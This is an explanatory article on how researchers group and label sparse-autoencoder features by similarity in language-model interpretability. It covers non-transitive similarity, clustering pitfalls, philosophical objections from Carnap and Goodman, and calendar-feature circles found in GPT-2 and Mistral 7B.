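# How reliable are groups and labels made by similarity in neural network interpretability?

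## What are features, and why are they grouped by similarity?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them from layer to layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how the network computes with them. In a language model, each layer produces one list, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers treat an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often several hundred or several thousand dimensions.

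Reading an activation neuron by neuron, one entry at a time, works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, according to *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more things than it has dimensions by using a direction in the space for each one, and these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few of the things are present at once.

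If that is right, directions are better units than neurons. A feature, in what follows, is a unit of a network's internal activity that an analysis treats as one thing, usually one direction of this kind. (Some papers call the learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for the property it is supposed to capture.)

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Researchers find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set, called the dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early demonstration of the method, found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons.

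The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an activation x and gives every feature a strength f, which is zero for most of them. The decoder holds one vector d per feature, the decoder vector, which is the direction that the feature adds when it is active. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where m is the size of the dictionary and b is a constant offset. Training pushes down two quantities together: the squared distance between x and x̂, and a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths. The penalty keeps most features silent. Some versions drop it and simply keep the k largest strengths.

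An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with only two entries, x = (4.0, 2.3), an offset of zero, and three features with decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder returns the strengths 2, 0 and 3. Then

x̂ = 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Now, 3.8 of d₁ plus 2.4 of d₂ lands on exactly the same point. Those strengths add up to 6.2, against 5 for the first recipe, so the penalty favours the first. With more features than dimensions there are usually many recipes for one activation, and the demand for sparsity picks among them. That demand comes from the researcher's tool. The language model itself never had to meet it, and much of the trouble with features starts there.

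### Why one concept turns up in many features

The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects which features it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from Anthropic's work. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. This replacement of one feature by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, reports another case from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A single weekday feature in a dictionary of 768 features becomes separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday feature's decoder vector is close to the mean of the new features'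 decoder vectors.

Larger dictionaries also merge concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features can represent every combination, with two active per input. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active per input, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The resulting "blue square" feature is related to everything blue and to everything square, so it is hard to assign to exactly one group.

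In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature stays inactive on them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that is active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, specific to the word "short", is active instead, and its decoder vector contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting this second feature's contribution hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than any other deletion did. When the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the vector, deleting the feature had little effect. The cause is again the pressure to use few active features. Since "short" always begins with S, one feature can carry both pieces of information. The team found absorption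 in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested.

Some concepts also have no natural number of parts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B against calendar years. Some features track the last digit and repeat every ten years, others track the decade, and no single feature represents "the year".

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a fixed set of basic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it does, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, finding the most common ones early. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models (models that turn a text into one vector for search and comparison). About 70% of the decoder vectors in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match, defined as a cosine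 of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In some hierarchies, a general feature faded in mid-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest one, which suggests that splitting may come mostly from too tight a limit on active features. This is the best evidence so far for stable features, but about 30% of the vectors lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, neither model is a chatbot, and the result depends on a similarity threshold.

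To learn how a model handles base64 or the calendar, a researcher has to collect the relevant features, which are scattered across the dictionary. The dictionaries people use have tens of thousands of features, too many to read through, so researchers usually start by looking for features that are similar to each other.

### Four ways for two features to be alike

The measure that takes the least computation is the cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the invented dictionary above, d₃ has a cosine of 0.6 with d₁ and 0.8 with d₂. Calculating it requires only the trained weights and no text. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives the low computation as one reason for using this measure.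 Another is that decoder vectors determine what a feature passes on to the rest of the model, whereas encoder weights also serve to limit interference between features.

A researcher can instead run the model over a body of text and count how often two features are active together. The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If both are active on 30 tokens and at least one on 120, the index is 0.25. Related measures weight each token by how strongly the features are active. All of these measures depend on the text, because two features that are often active together in computer code may never be active together in novels.

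Measuring the causal similarity of two features requires an intervention. The researcher deletes one feature's contribution from the activation, runs the rest of the model, and records how the output changes. The researcher then does the same for the other feature and measures how closely the two sets of changes agree.

The last measure compares descriptions of the features. A language model writes a short description of each feature, and a person or another model rates how similar the descriptions are. This measure is the closest to what people mean when they say that two features are about the same thing, but it is also the least directly tied to the network, because the model that writes the descriptions is given only a sample of text.

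Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, list these four and warn that they can disagree. They prove that even when the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, two features' decoder vectors can have a cosine of 1 though the features are never active together, or a cosine of 0 though they are active in perfect step. This can happen because whether a feature is active depends on the encoder, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses, while the cosine depends only on the decoder.

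Absorption can produce two SAE latents that are similar by decoder cosine but never active together. Chanin and colleagues built a toy world in which a general feature is present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always alongside the general one. The trained SAE learned one decoder vector along the general direction and another along the sum of the two directions. The two features' directions are perpendicular, so if the sum weights them equally, the cosine between the learned vectors is 1/√2, or about 0.71. (This figure is calculated from the set-up and is not a reported measurement.) The first latent is active only when the specific feature is absent and the second only when it is present, so their Jaccard index is 0.

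Causal similarity is also 0 here, even though both features pass on the same general information. Suvorikova and colleagues compute it by multiplying the two features' effects on each input, and one of those effects is always zero.

When Leask and colleagues compared features of two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder cosine and activation similarity were closely related for pairs with a cosine above 0.5, with one accounting for 87% of the variance in the other. For most very similar pairs in that model, it may therefore matter little which measure a researcher uses. The choice does matter for the exceptions, and absorption produces exceptions systematically.

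### From pairwise similarity to a named group

Similarity holds between two features at a time and is a matter of degree, but a feature is either in a group or not. Researchers usually want a partition, which divides the set of features into groups so that each feature is in exactly one. A clustering method is a rule for producing a partition from the similarities.

Connected-components clustering links every pair of features whose similarity is above a threshold and groups all features connected by a path of links, so a long chain of neighbours can form one group. Complete linkage merges two groups only if their least similar members are similar enough. K-means divides the feature vectors into a preset number of groups, placing each vector in the group with the nearest average. Spectral clustering treats the similarities as a weighted network and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from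 it to divide the network where connections are weak. HDBSCAN groups features in dense regions and leaves the rest ungrouped, so its output is a partition only if any remaining features are also assigned to groups.

Papers group features in different ways. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses spectral clustering of decoder vectors for GPT-2. For Mistral-7B, it links vectors whose cosine similarity is at least 0.5 and treats each connected component as a group. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant of k-means that groups vectors around shared subspaces instead of averages, once with 512 groups and once with 768. Leask and colleagues link features between a smaller and a larger dictionary and take connected components, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

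Researchers generally measure similarity first and then cluster, and both steps require choices that the data don't determine. To measure similarity, they choose one of the four measures and, for most of them, a body of text. To cluster, they choose a method and its threshold or number of groups. Bussmann and Leask say they chose their threshold of 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", though they had a functional reason for it. When they added features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 one at a time to a dictionary of 768, most features above the threshold made the reconstruction worse, as expected of duplicates, and nearly all of those below it made it better. But 281 of the 879 features above the threshold, about a third, also improved the reconstruction, so the threshold puts many features on the wrong side even though it sits near a real change in behaviour.

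Someone then reads passages on which the features are active, and has to choose which ones. It is natural to start with the passages where the features are most active. These tend to appear to follow a clear pattern, but passages where the features are only weakly active may show something else.

The last step is writing the label, which a language model does in large studies. In the standard procedure for a single feature, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the model is given samples of text in which the feature is active and writes a description. The model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Descriptions of the first five features in one of their dictionaries scored from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5,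 along with some names and nouns). Both descriptions sound plausible, so a reader would need the scores to tell which one better predicts its feature's activity.

Labelling a group takes an extra step. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions and top examples of all the features in a group and asked what the features had in common. In a follow-up test, the model had to choose which of five features matched a group description. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the group labels carried real information. However, researchers have to decide what to ask the model, and asking for the common behaviour assumes that there is one.

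These procedures return groups whether or not the features form distinct clusters. K-means set to 512, for example, divides any dictionary's vectors into 512 groups. We can't tell from the output alone whether the three base64 features belong together because of how the model works or because someone set the threshold at 0.7. We should call a group a category only if it meets further conditions. Its members should resemble one another, not just some neighbour in the group, and another reasonable measure, threshold or training run should produce roughly the same group. The members should also have related functions in the model, as we assume when we draw them as a single node in a circuit diagram. The label should fit the members and exclude other features.

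## Is similarity between features transitive?

Some relations sort a set into separate groups without any further decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of being the same model of car. This relation puts every Volkswagen Beetle into one class, and no car belongs to two classes. Such a relation is called an equivalence relation, which means that it is reflexive (every item has the relation to itself), symmetric (if a has it to b, then b has it to a), and transitive (if a has it to b and b has it to c, then a has it to c).

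An equivalence relation partitions items into groups that don't overlap. To see why, consider the collection of everything that an item x is related to. By reflexivity, x is in its own collection, so every item is in at least one. If the collections of x and y share an item z, then x is related to z, and z is related to y by symmetry, so x is related to y by transitivity. By the same reasoning, everything in y's collection is in x's and vice versa, so the two collections are the same. Different collections therefore have no members in common. Conversely, being in the same group of a partition is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so a relation that lacks any of these properties doesn't match any partition.

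Now suppose two features count as similar if their decoder vectors have a cosine of at least 0.7. This relation is reflexive, since every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, and symmetric, since the order of the vectors doesn't matter, but it isn't transitive. For example, imagine that the decoder vectors of two invented features, "blue" and "square", are at right angles, and that the decoder vector of a third, "blue square", weights their directions equally. Then, as in the absorption example, "blue square" has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of the others, so it counts as similar to both. But "blue" and "square" have a cosine of 0, so they don't count as similar to each other.

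In mathematics, a tolerance relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. A higher similarity threshold makes failures of transitivity rarer but doesn't rule them out, because small differences can always add up to one that is too large. Changing the measure doesn't rule them out either. If one feature is active on tokens 1 and 2, a second only on token 1 and a third only on token 2, the first has a Jaccard index of 0.5 with each of the others, but the second and third have an index of 0 because they are never active together.

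### Two ways to force a grouping

A fourth invented feature makes the options easier to compare. "Large square" combines the direction for square, in equal measure, with a direction for large that is at right angles to the other two. The cosines are then:

| | blue | blue square | square | large square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **blue** | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| **blue square** | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
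| **square** | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| **large square** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.7 the similar pairs form a chain, from "blue" to "blue square" to "square" to "large square".

One way to make the relation transitive is to add the missing pairs. The result, called the transitive closure, is the smallest equivalence relation that contains all the original pairs, and its classes are the connected components. In the example, this gives a proper partition with all four features in one group, but three of the group's six pairs have a cosine below the threshold, including "blue" and "large square", whose cosine is 0.

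The other repair is to keep the links as they are and find sets in which every pair is similar and to which no other feature can be added without breaking that rule. Graph theorists call these sets maximal cliques. The example has three: "blue" with "blue square", "blue square" with "square", and "square" with "large square". No group contains a dissimilar pair, but the groups overlap. The overlap is informative here, since "blue square" concerns both blue and square, but it means that a researcher can't give each feature one group and one label. There can also be very many groups, since 30 features can form up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, maximal cliques.

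Complete linkage, which compares two groups by their least similar members, avoids both dissimilar members within a group and overlaps between groups. But it also separates some similar pairs, and which ones it separates can depend on tiny differences in similarity. The three links in the example are equally strong. If the algorithm first merges "blue" with "blue square", it then merges "square" with "large square". If it first merges "blue square" with "square", it leaves the other two features ungrouped.

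### How dissimilar can two neighbours of one feature be?

Cosine similarity isn't transitive, but it isn't completely unconstrained either. Suppose a has a cosine of s with b, and b has a cosine of t with c. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives a lower limit for the cosine of a and c from the angles. Write α for the angle between a and b, and β for the angle between b and c. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between a and c is at most α + β. Since the cosine falls as an angle grows from 0° to 180°, the cosine of a and c is at least cos(α + β), provided that α + β is no more than 180°, which is always so when s and t are positive. *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) writes the same limit as cos(arccos s + arccos t). The addition formula turns it into

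cos(a, c) ≥ cos α cos β − sin α sin β = st − √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

and when the two links are equally strong, this simplifies to 2s² − 1.

If the cosine between a and b and the cosine between b and c are both 0.9, the cosine between a and c is therefore at least 0.62. This minimum falls to −0.02 when both are 0.7, and to −0.5 when both are 0.5. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between a and c, two equal cosines must each be at least √0.85, or about 0.92. These minimums are the best possible given only s and t, because three vectors in one plane, with b between a and c, reach them exactly. The small dictionary used earlier to explain sparse autoencoders is an example. Its third decoder vector has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the other two, which are at right angles, so their cosine equals the minimum from the formula, 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

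Leask and colleagues (for GPT-2) and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg both matched features between dictionaries at a cosine threshold of 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so two such steps can add up to slightly more than a right angle. If features a and c both match b, we therefore can't conclude that a resembles c. The word "match" suggests that the features are the same, but matches at 0.7 can't be chained from one dictionary to a second and then a third. Lower thresholds guarantee even less. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, which allows the cosine between a and c to be as low as −0.68.

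These figures are for the worst case. To see what is typical, split a into a part along b and a part at right angles to it, and do the same with c. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

a = s·b + √(1 − s²)·u and c = t·b + √(1 − t²)·v

where u and v are the directions in which a and c deviate from b. Multiplying out gives

cos(a, c) = st + √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))·(u·v)

In the worst case, u and v point in opposite directions, so u·v is −1. If the two deviations are independent, u·v is close to 0, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The outer cosine is then about st, or s² if the links are equal. With 768 dimensions and two links of 0.7, it would usually be within 0.04 of 0.49.

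The case is more favourable if a, b and c are all scattered independently around a common centre. Then b has no special position between the other two, and all three pairs have about the same cosine. The table gives the outer cosine for each case, calculated from the formula rather than measured on a real dictionary.

| Each link | Opposite deviations (worst case) | Independent deviations | Scatter around a common centre |
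|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Independence is still not enough to make similarity transitive at the threshold. If both links are exactly 0.7, the outer pair's similarity is typically 0.49, and both links would have to be about 0.84 for it to reach 0.7. So we should expect transitivity to fail for links near the threshold, even without an unlucky arrangement of vectors, unless the outer features have something in common beyond their similarity to the middle one.

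Real decoder vectors aren't random, so their similarity can be more or less transitive than it would be for random vectors. Several near-copies of one feature would be scattered around a centre, and their similarity would be almost transitive. Features that follow one another along a curve, as features for successive years might, come closer to the worst case, since the middle one lies between its neighbours. A single dictionary could easily contain both. Calculating the third cosine shows how similar the outer two features are, and takes no more work than calculating either of the first two.

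### Similar to each other, but with nothing in common

Philosophers found a serious flaw in grouping by maximal cliques decades before sparse autoencoders, though cliques seem the safer repair because every member of a group resembles every other. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (the *Aufbau*, 1928), Rudolf Carnap tried to define qualities such as colours from a single relation between "elementary experiences". Each elementary experience is everything a person experiences at one moment. The relation holds between two of them when the person remembers one as similar to the other in some part.

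*New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* (Leitgeb, 2008) reconstructs Carnap's similarity between experiences as a threshold relation, like the ones researchers use for features. Two experiences are similar if they contain, say, colour patches whose distance in colour and position is within a fixed limit. Carnap knew that this relation wasn't transitive. He grouped the experiences into maximal cliques, which he called similarity circles, and accepted that the circles overlap. For example, an experience of a purple patch can share one circle with an experience of red and another with an experience of blue.

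The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised two objections to Carnap's method in 1951. The first is called imperfect community, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with six experiences. Experiences 1, 2 and 4 share a quality A, 2, 3 and 5 share B, and 4, 5 and 6 share C. Carnap's method finds these three groups, but it also finds a fourth, made up of 2, 4 and 5. Each pair in this fourth group shares a quality (2 and 4 share A, 2 and 5 share B, and 4 and 5 share C), but all three have no quality in common.

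The same thing can happen with decoder vectors. Suppose the vectors for "blue square", "large square" and "large blue" are each an equal mixture of two orthogonal directions. Every pair shares one direction and so has a cosine of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 (the value one of the papers described earlier used for Mistral-7B) would make the three a clique, although no direction is common to all of them. The vectors for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", built in the same way, also have pairwise cosines of 0.5, but all three share blue. A clustering method that uses only the cosines therefore cannot distinguish the group with a common property from the group without one.

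Goodman's other objection, companionship, is that the method misses some groups. If every experience with quality A also has quality B, the A-experiences always belong to the larger set of B-experiences. The method keeps only maximal sets, so A never gets its own group. Weekday features could likewise disappear into a wider group of date features if all the date features are similar to one another at the chosen threshold. Carnap's relation was all-or-nothing, but cosine similarity comes in degrees, so a researcher can raise the threshold until the weekday features separate, though this may also break up other groups.

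Carnap saw these difficulties but thought they would arise only in exceptional circumstances, when a person's experience wasn't varied enough. Leitgeb argues that they are extremely likely. He says they arise because a list of similar pairs doesn't record which qualities made each pair similar. Summarising Goodman, Lam (2018) adds in *Why "is at"?* that Carnap's system can't detect when one of the two problems has arisen.

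That seems right for a list of similar pairs, but interpretability researchers have more information than that. Leitgeb mentions a repair by the philosopher Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra that uses degrees of similarity and further objects for comparison. The equivalent here would be to compare each group with features outside it. A feature for blue alone would have a cosine of 0.71 with all three members of the group that shares blue. It would have the same cosine with "blue square" and "large blue", but 0 with "large square". This method depends on the dictionary containing such a feature, which feature splitting may have removed.

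Goodman later turned against similarity in general. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", quoted on the blog Evolving Thoughts, he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He objected that calling two things similar tells us very little until we say in what respect. Quine (1969) likewise wrote of the "dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity". Interpretability researchers can partly answer this objection, because the cosine between decoder vectors compares features in a specific respect, the direction they add to the activation. But the objection applies again if someone assumes that features with similar decoder vectors are also similar in what activates them or in what they do.

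### Similarity as people judge it

Comparing written descriptions of features relies on human language, and often on human judgement, which has no lower limit of the kind that cosines have. The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), questioned whether similarity behaves like closeness in space. In his best-known example, based on William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He didn't claim that this refutes the triangle inequality, since ratings of similarity have no natural zero point and adding a large enough constant to every distance makes the inequality hold. But the example shows that the basis for similarity can change from one link to the next, as it does in an imperfect community.

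Tversky also tested whether similarity is symmetric. He showed 69 students 21 pairs of countries and asked them which order they preferred in the statement "a is similar to b". Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. Tversky attributed this to people giving more weight to the distinctive attributes of the thing they are comparing than to those of the thing they compare it with.

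His formula for this includes measures that are useful for features. In one version, the similarity of a to b is

f(A∩B) / (f(A∩B) + α·f(A−B) + β·f(B−A))

where A and B are the sets of attributes of the two items, f measures the size or importance of a set, and α and β weight what is distinctive about each item. Let the attributes be the tokens on which a feature is active, and let f count them. With α = β = 1, the formula is the Jaccard index. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the share of a's tokens on which b is also active.

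Suppose a "Monday" feature is active on 100 tokens and a "weekday" feature is active on 700, including all of those 100. Their Jaccard index is 100/700, or 0.14, so they look unrelated. The one-sided measure is 1 from "Monday" to "weekday", because "weekday" is active on every "Monday" token, and 0.14 in the other direction. These values fit a narrow feature inside a broad one. A threshold on this measure gives a relation that isn't even symmetric, so it is further from a partition than the cosine relation, but it distinguishes a pair of duplicate features from a pair in which one is a special case of the other.

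Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, compared learned word vectors with human associations. The human data came from about 6,000 people who saw cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. The researchers looked for triples in which the first word strongly suggests the second and the second strongly suggests the third, then checked how strongly the first suggests the third. In the human data, the first word often hardly suggested the third, even when the other two associations were very strong, as with "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle".

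Word2Vec and GloVe, two widely used methods of turning words into vectors, didn't reproduce the pattern. When the first two links were very strong, the team found no triples with a weak third link. They still found none when they replaced the cosine with a probability calculated from the vectors, which doesn't have to be symmetric. The pattern did appear in a topic model, which represents a word by the subjects it tends to occur with, and in simple counts of which words occur near each other.

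The experiment measured association, which isn't quite similarity, since "belt" brings "buckle" to mind but a belt doesn't resemble a buckle. None of the models predicted human associations well overall, with rank correlations of 0.27 at most. Still, the difference between people and vectors is relevant to grouping. The vectors for "asteroid" and "buckle" can't both have very high cosine similarity to the vector for "belt" unless they are also similar to each other, but the descriptions of two unrelated features can both mention belts. A researcher who groups features by their descriptions can therefore connect features through a single ambiguous word, even when their decoder vectors are far apart.

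### Counting the unavoidable errors

If no partition fits a similarity relation exactly, we can still ask how closely the best one fits. This is called correlation clustering, which the computer scientists Nikhil Bansal, Avrim Blum and Shuchi Chawla introduced in the early 2000s. The input labels every pair as "similar" or "dissimilar". A partition makes an error when it puts a similar pair in different groups or a dissimilar pair in the same group, and the aim is to find the partition with the fewest errors. Nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

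Three features are the fewest that can force a grouping error. This happens when a is similar to b and b is similar to c, but a is dissimilar to c. Each of the five ways to group them gets at least one pair wrong. Putting all three together makes one error, on the pair a and c. Separating only a or only c also makes one error, because it splits a similar pair. Keeping all three apart makes two errors, and grouping a with c while leaving out b makes three.

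A similarity relation that contains no such triangles is transitive, and its connected components fit every verdict. If it does contain some, any collection of them in which no two share a pair gives a minimum for the errors a clustering method must make, because each triangle in the collection forces a separate error. Building such a collection is much easier than finding the best partition. For a large dictionary, finding the best partition can be prohibitively slow, since 49,152 features form about 1.2 billion pairs.

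At a threshold of 0.7, the four invented features from earlier contain two such triangles. One consists of "blue", "blue square" and "square", and the other of "blue square", "square" and "large square". Both include the pair "blue square" and "square", so separating that pair can resolve both triangles with a single error. The best partition does this by grouping "blue" with "blue square" and "square" with "large square". The transitive closure puts all four features in one group, which results in three errors.

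Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes "blue square" and "large square" similar too. The best partition still makes one error, but it now leaves "blue" alone and groups "blue square" with "square" and "large square". Both thresholds are in use, and they give the same error count, so we can't use that count to choose between them or to decide whether "blue square" belongs with "blue" or with "square".

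## When does a chain of similar features make a false cluster?

Grouping features by connected components is a form of single linkage, a clustering method that merges groups one step at a time. These successive merges can put dissimilar features in the same group.

Single linkage starts with each feature in its own group. At each step it merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of features not yet together, and it stops when no remaining pair reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four decoder vectors, A, B, C and D, lie in one plane at angles of 0°, 37°, 90° and 131°. A and B have the highest cosine, 0.80, so they merge first, and C and D merge next at 0.75. The most similar pair across the two groups is then B and C, with a cosine of 0.60, so all four vectors merge into one group. A and D end up together despite their cosine of −0.66, because single linkage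 merges groups based only on their most similar pair.

Any two features have a level at which they first share a group, which is the weakest link in the strongest chain between them. For A and D it is 0.60. These levels follow a simple rule for any features x, y and z:

level(x, z) ≥ the smaller of level(x, y) and level(y, z)

Single linkage makes similarity transitive at every threshold by replacing each cosine with a chain level, the highest threshold at which a chain of links joins the two vectors. For distances, this transitivity is the ultrametric inequality, which *On morphological hierarchical representations for image processing and spatial data clustering* (Soille and Najman, 2012) calls a key property of hierarchical clustering. A chain level can be far higher than the cosine it replaces. At a threshold of 0.5, each link can span 60°, so three links can join a vector to its exact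 opposite.

The links that form a false cluster are unlikely to arise by chance. In the 4,096-dimensional activations of Mistral 7B, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.016, so two features with a cosine of 0.5 are almost certainly related. False clusters come instead from features that really are similar to two different things.

Statisticians speak of a "chaining effect", a phrase that Soille and Najman find somewhat misleading because chaining is the principle of the method. *A Density-Sensitive Hierarchical Clustering Method* (Martínez-Pérez, 2012) distinguishes several meanings of the phrase. In one, a group grows by absorbing single items that could otherwise have started their own groups. In others, two groups with dense centres far apart merge because one outlying pair happens to be close, or because a thin line of isolated points connects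 them. Such mergers could put unrelated features under one label.

### A week and a bridge

Chaining can also produce a correct cluster. For example, seven features, one for each day of the week, might have decoder vectors spaced evenly around a circle in one plane. Neighbouring days would be about 51° apart, with a cosine of 0.62. Days two apart would have a cosine of −0.22, and days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday, −0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, only 7 of the 21 pairs, the neighbouring days, count as similar. But those links connect all seven days, so connected components puts them in one cluster, which is correct if the model stores the days as positions on a circle.

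In the earlier example, "blue square" links "blue" and "square" because it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Connected components with a threshold of 0.5 therefore also puts all three in one group. The group is false if the model handles colour and shape separately.

We can't tell which group is the false cluster by checking how dissimilar its members are. The week is a real structure, yet two-thirds of its pairs fall below the threshold, compared with one-third in the bridge. Its lowest cosine is also lower, at −0.90 compared with 0.

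No single threshold keeps the days of the week together and also separates "blue" from "square". The first requires a threshold of 0.62 or less, and the second requires one above 0.71. At 0.7, the days would split into seven single features, while "blue" and "square" would stay in one group. The number of features on the circle also matters. Twelve evenly spaced months form one group easily because neighbouring months have a similarity of 0.87, but four evenly spaced seasons are at right angles, so any threshold above zero separates them. At a threshold of 0.5, a flat, evenly spaced circle needs at least six features to form one group.

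A more informative test is to remove features one at a time. If we delete any single day, the other six still form a chain, but deleting "blue square" leaves "blue" and "square" unconnected. The test is easy to run on a real dictionary because it only requires finding the features whose removal splits a group. However, it would also flag a genuine open curve. For example, if features for successive decades lie along an arc, deleting one in the middle splits the arc in two. The test would also miss a false cluster whose bridge consists of two near-identical features, because the group stays connected when either one is deleted.

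Decoder vectors alone may not be enough to answer this question. We also need to know where the model's activations lie in the plane. If blue things and square things occur independently, the plane is just two separate axes. Activations for the days of the week would instead lie around a ring, and no choice of axes would divide the ring into independent parts.

### Searching two models for circles

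Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, built a search for such rings on this idea. They argue that the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours covering a circle with many features. Two features could span the plane, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the penalty discourages. With more features available, each can cover a short stretch of the circle and have a decoder vector similar to those of its neighbours, so a circle should appear as a chain of similar features.

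They first tested this on artificial data. An autoencoder with ten features, trained on points from one circle, spread its decoder vectors around the circle with no preferred positions. They then trained one with 64 features on two circles in perpendicular planes. Spectral clustering, set to find two groups, separated the features of the two circles exactly. This was an easy case because the planes were perpendicular and the team knew how many circles there were.

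For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups, averaging 25 features each. For each group they rebuilt the activations using only that group's features, skipping inputs on which none was active. They then used principal component analysis to project the result onto its main directions of variation. They inspected roughly 500 of the groups by eye and picked the three they found most interesting. In these, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle.

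They also defined two numerical tests of whether a two-dimensional pattern can be taken apart. The separability index asks whether it is really two independent quantities. It rotates the axes through 1,000 angles, measures at each angle how much one coordinate reveals about the other, and takes the lowest value:

S = min I(a; b)

Here a and b are the two coordinates and I is their mutual information, which is zero when they are independent. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a pair that often occurs together but should count as two features. The mixture index is meant to detect patterns that combine things that occur at different times. It is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band across the plane, with a half-width of one-tenth of the points' typical distance from the band's centre line. For example, if many inputs are blue but not square,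 they all lie along one axis and fall inside such a band. A pattern that can't be split into simpler features should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The tests ranked the calendar groups near the top, but some other groups ranked higher. Ranked by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the two scores were combined another way, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months dropped to 105th. The team say they don't know whether the other high-scoring groups are real structures they failed to interpret. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which groups to look at first, but a person still has to recognise the circle.

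Spectral clustering was too hard to run on Mistral 7B's 65,536 features, so the researchers used a form of connected components instead. They linked each feature to the two others with the highest cosines, deleted links below 0.5, and treated each set of features that remained connected as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups in layer 8, with between 2 and 1,000 features each. Of the roughly 2,000 groups they inspected by hand, only two, or about one in a thousand, were both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. These were the days and the months, which were again arranged in circles.

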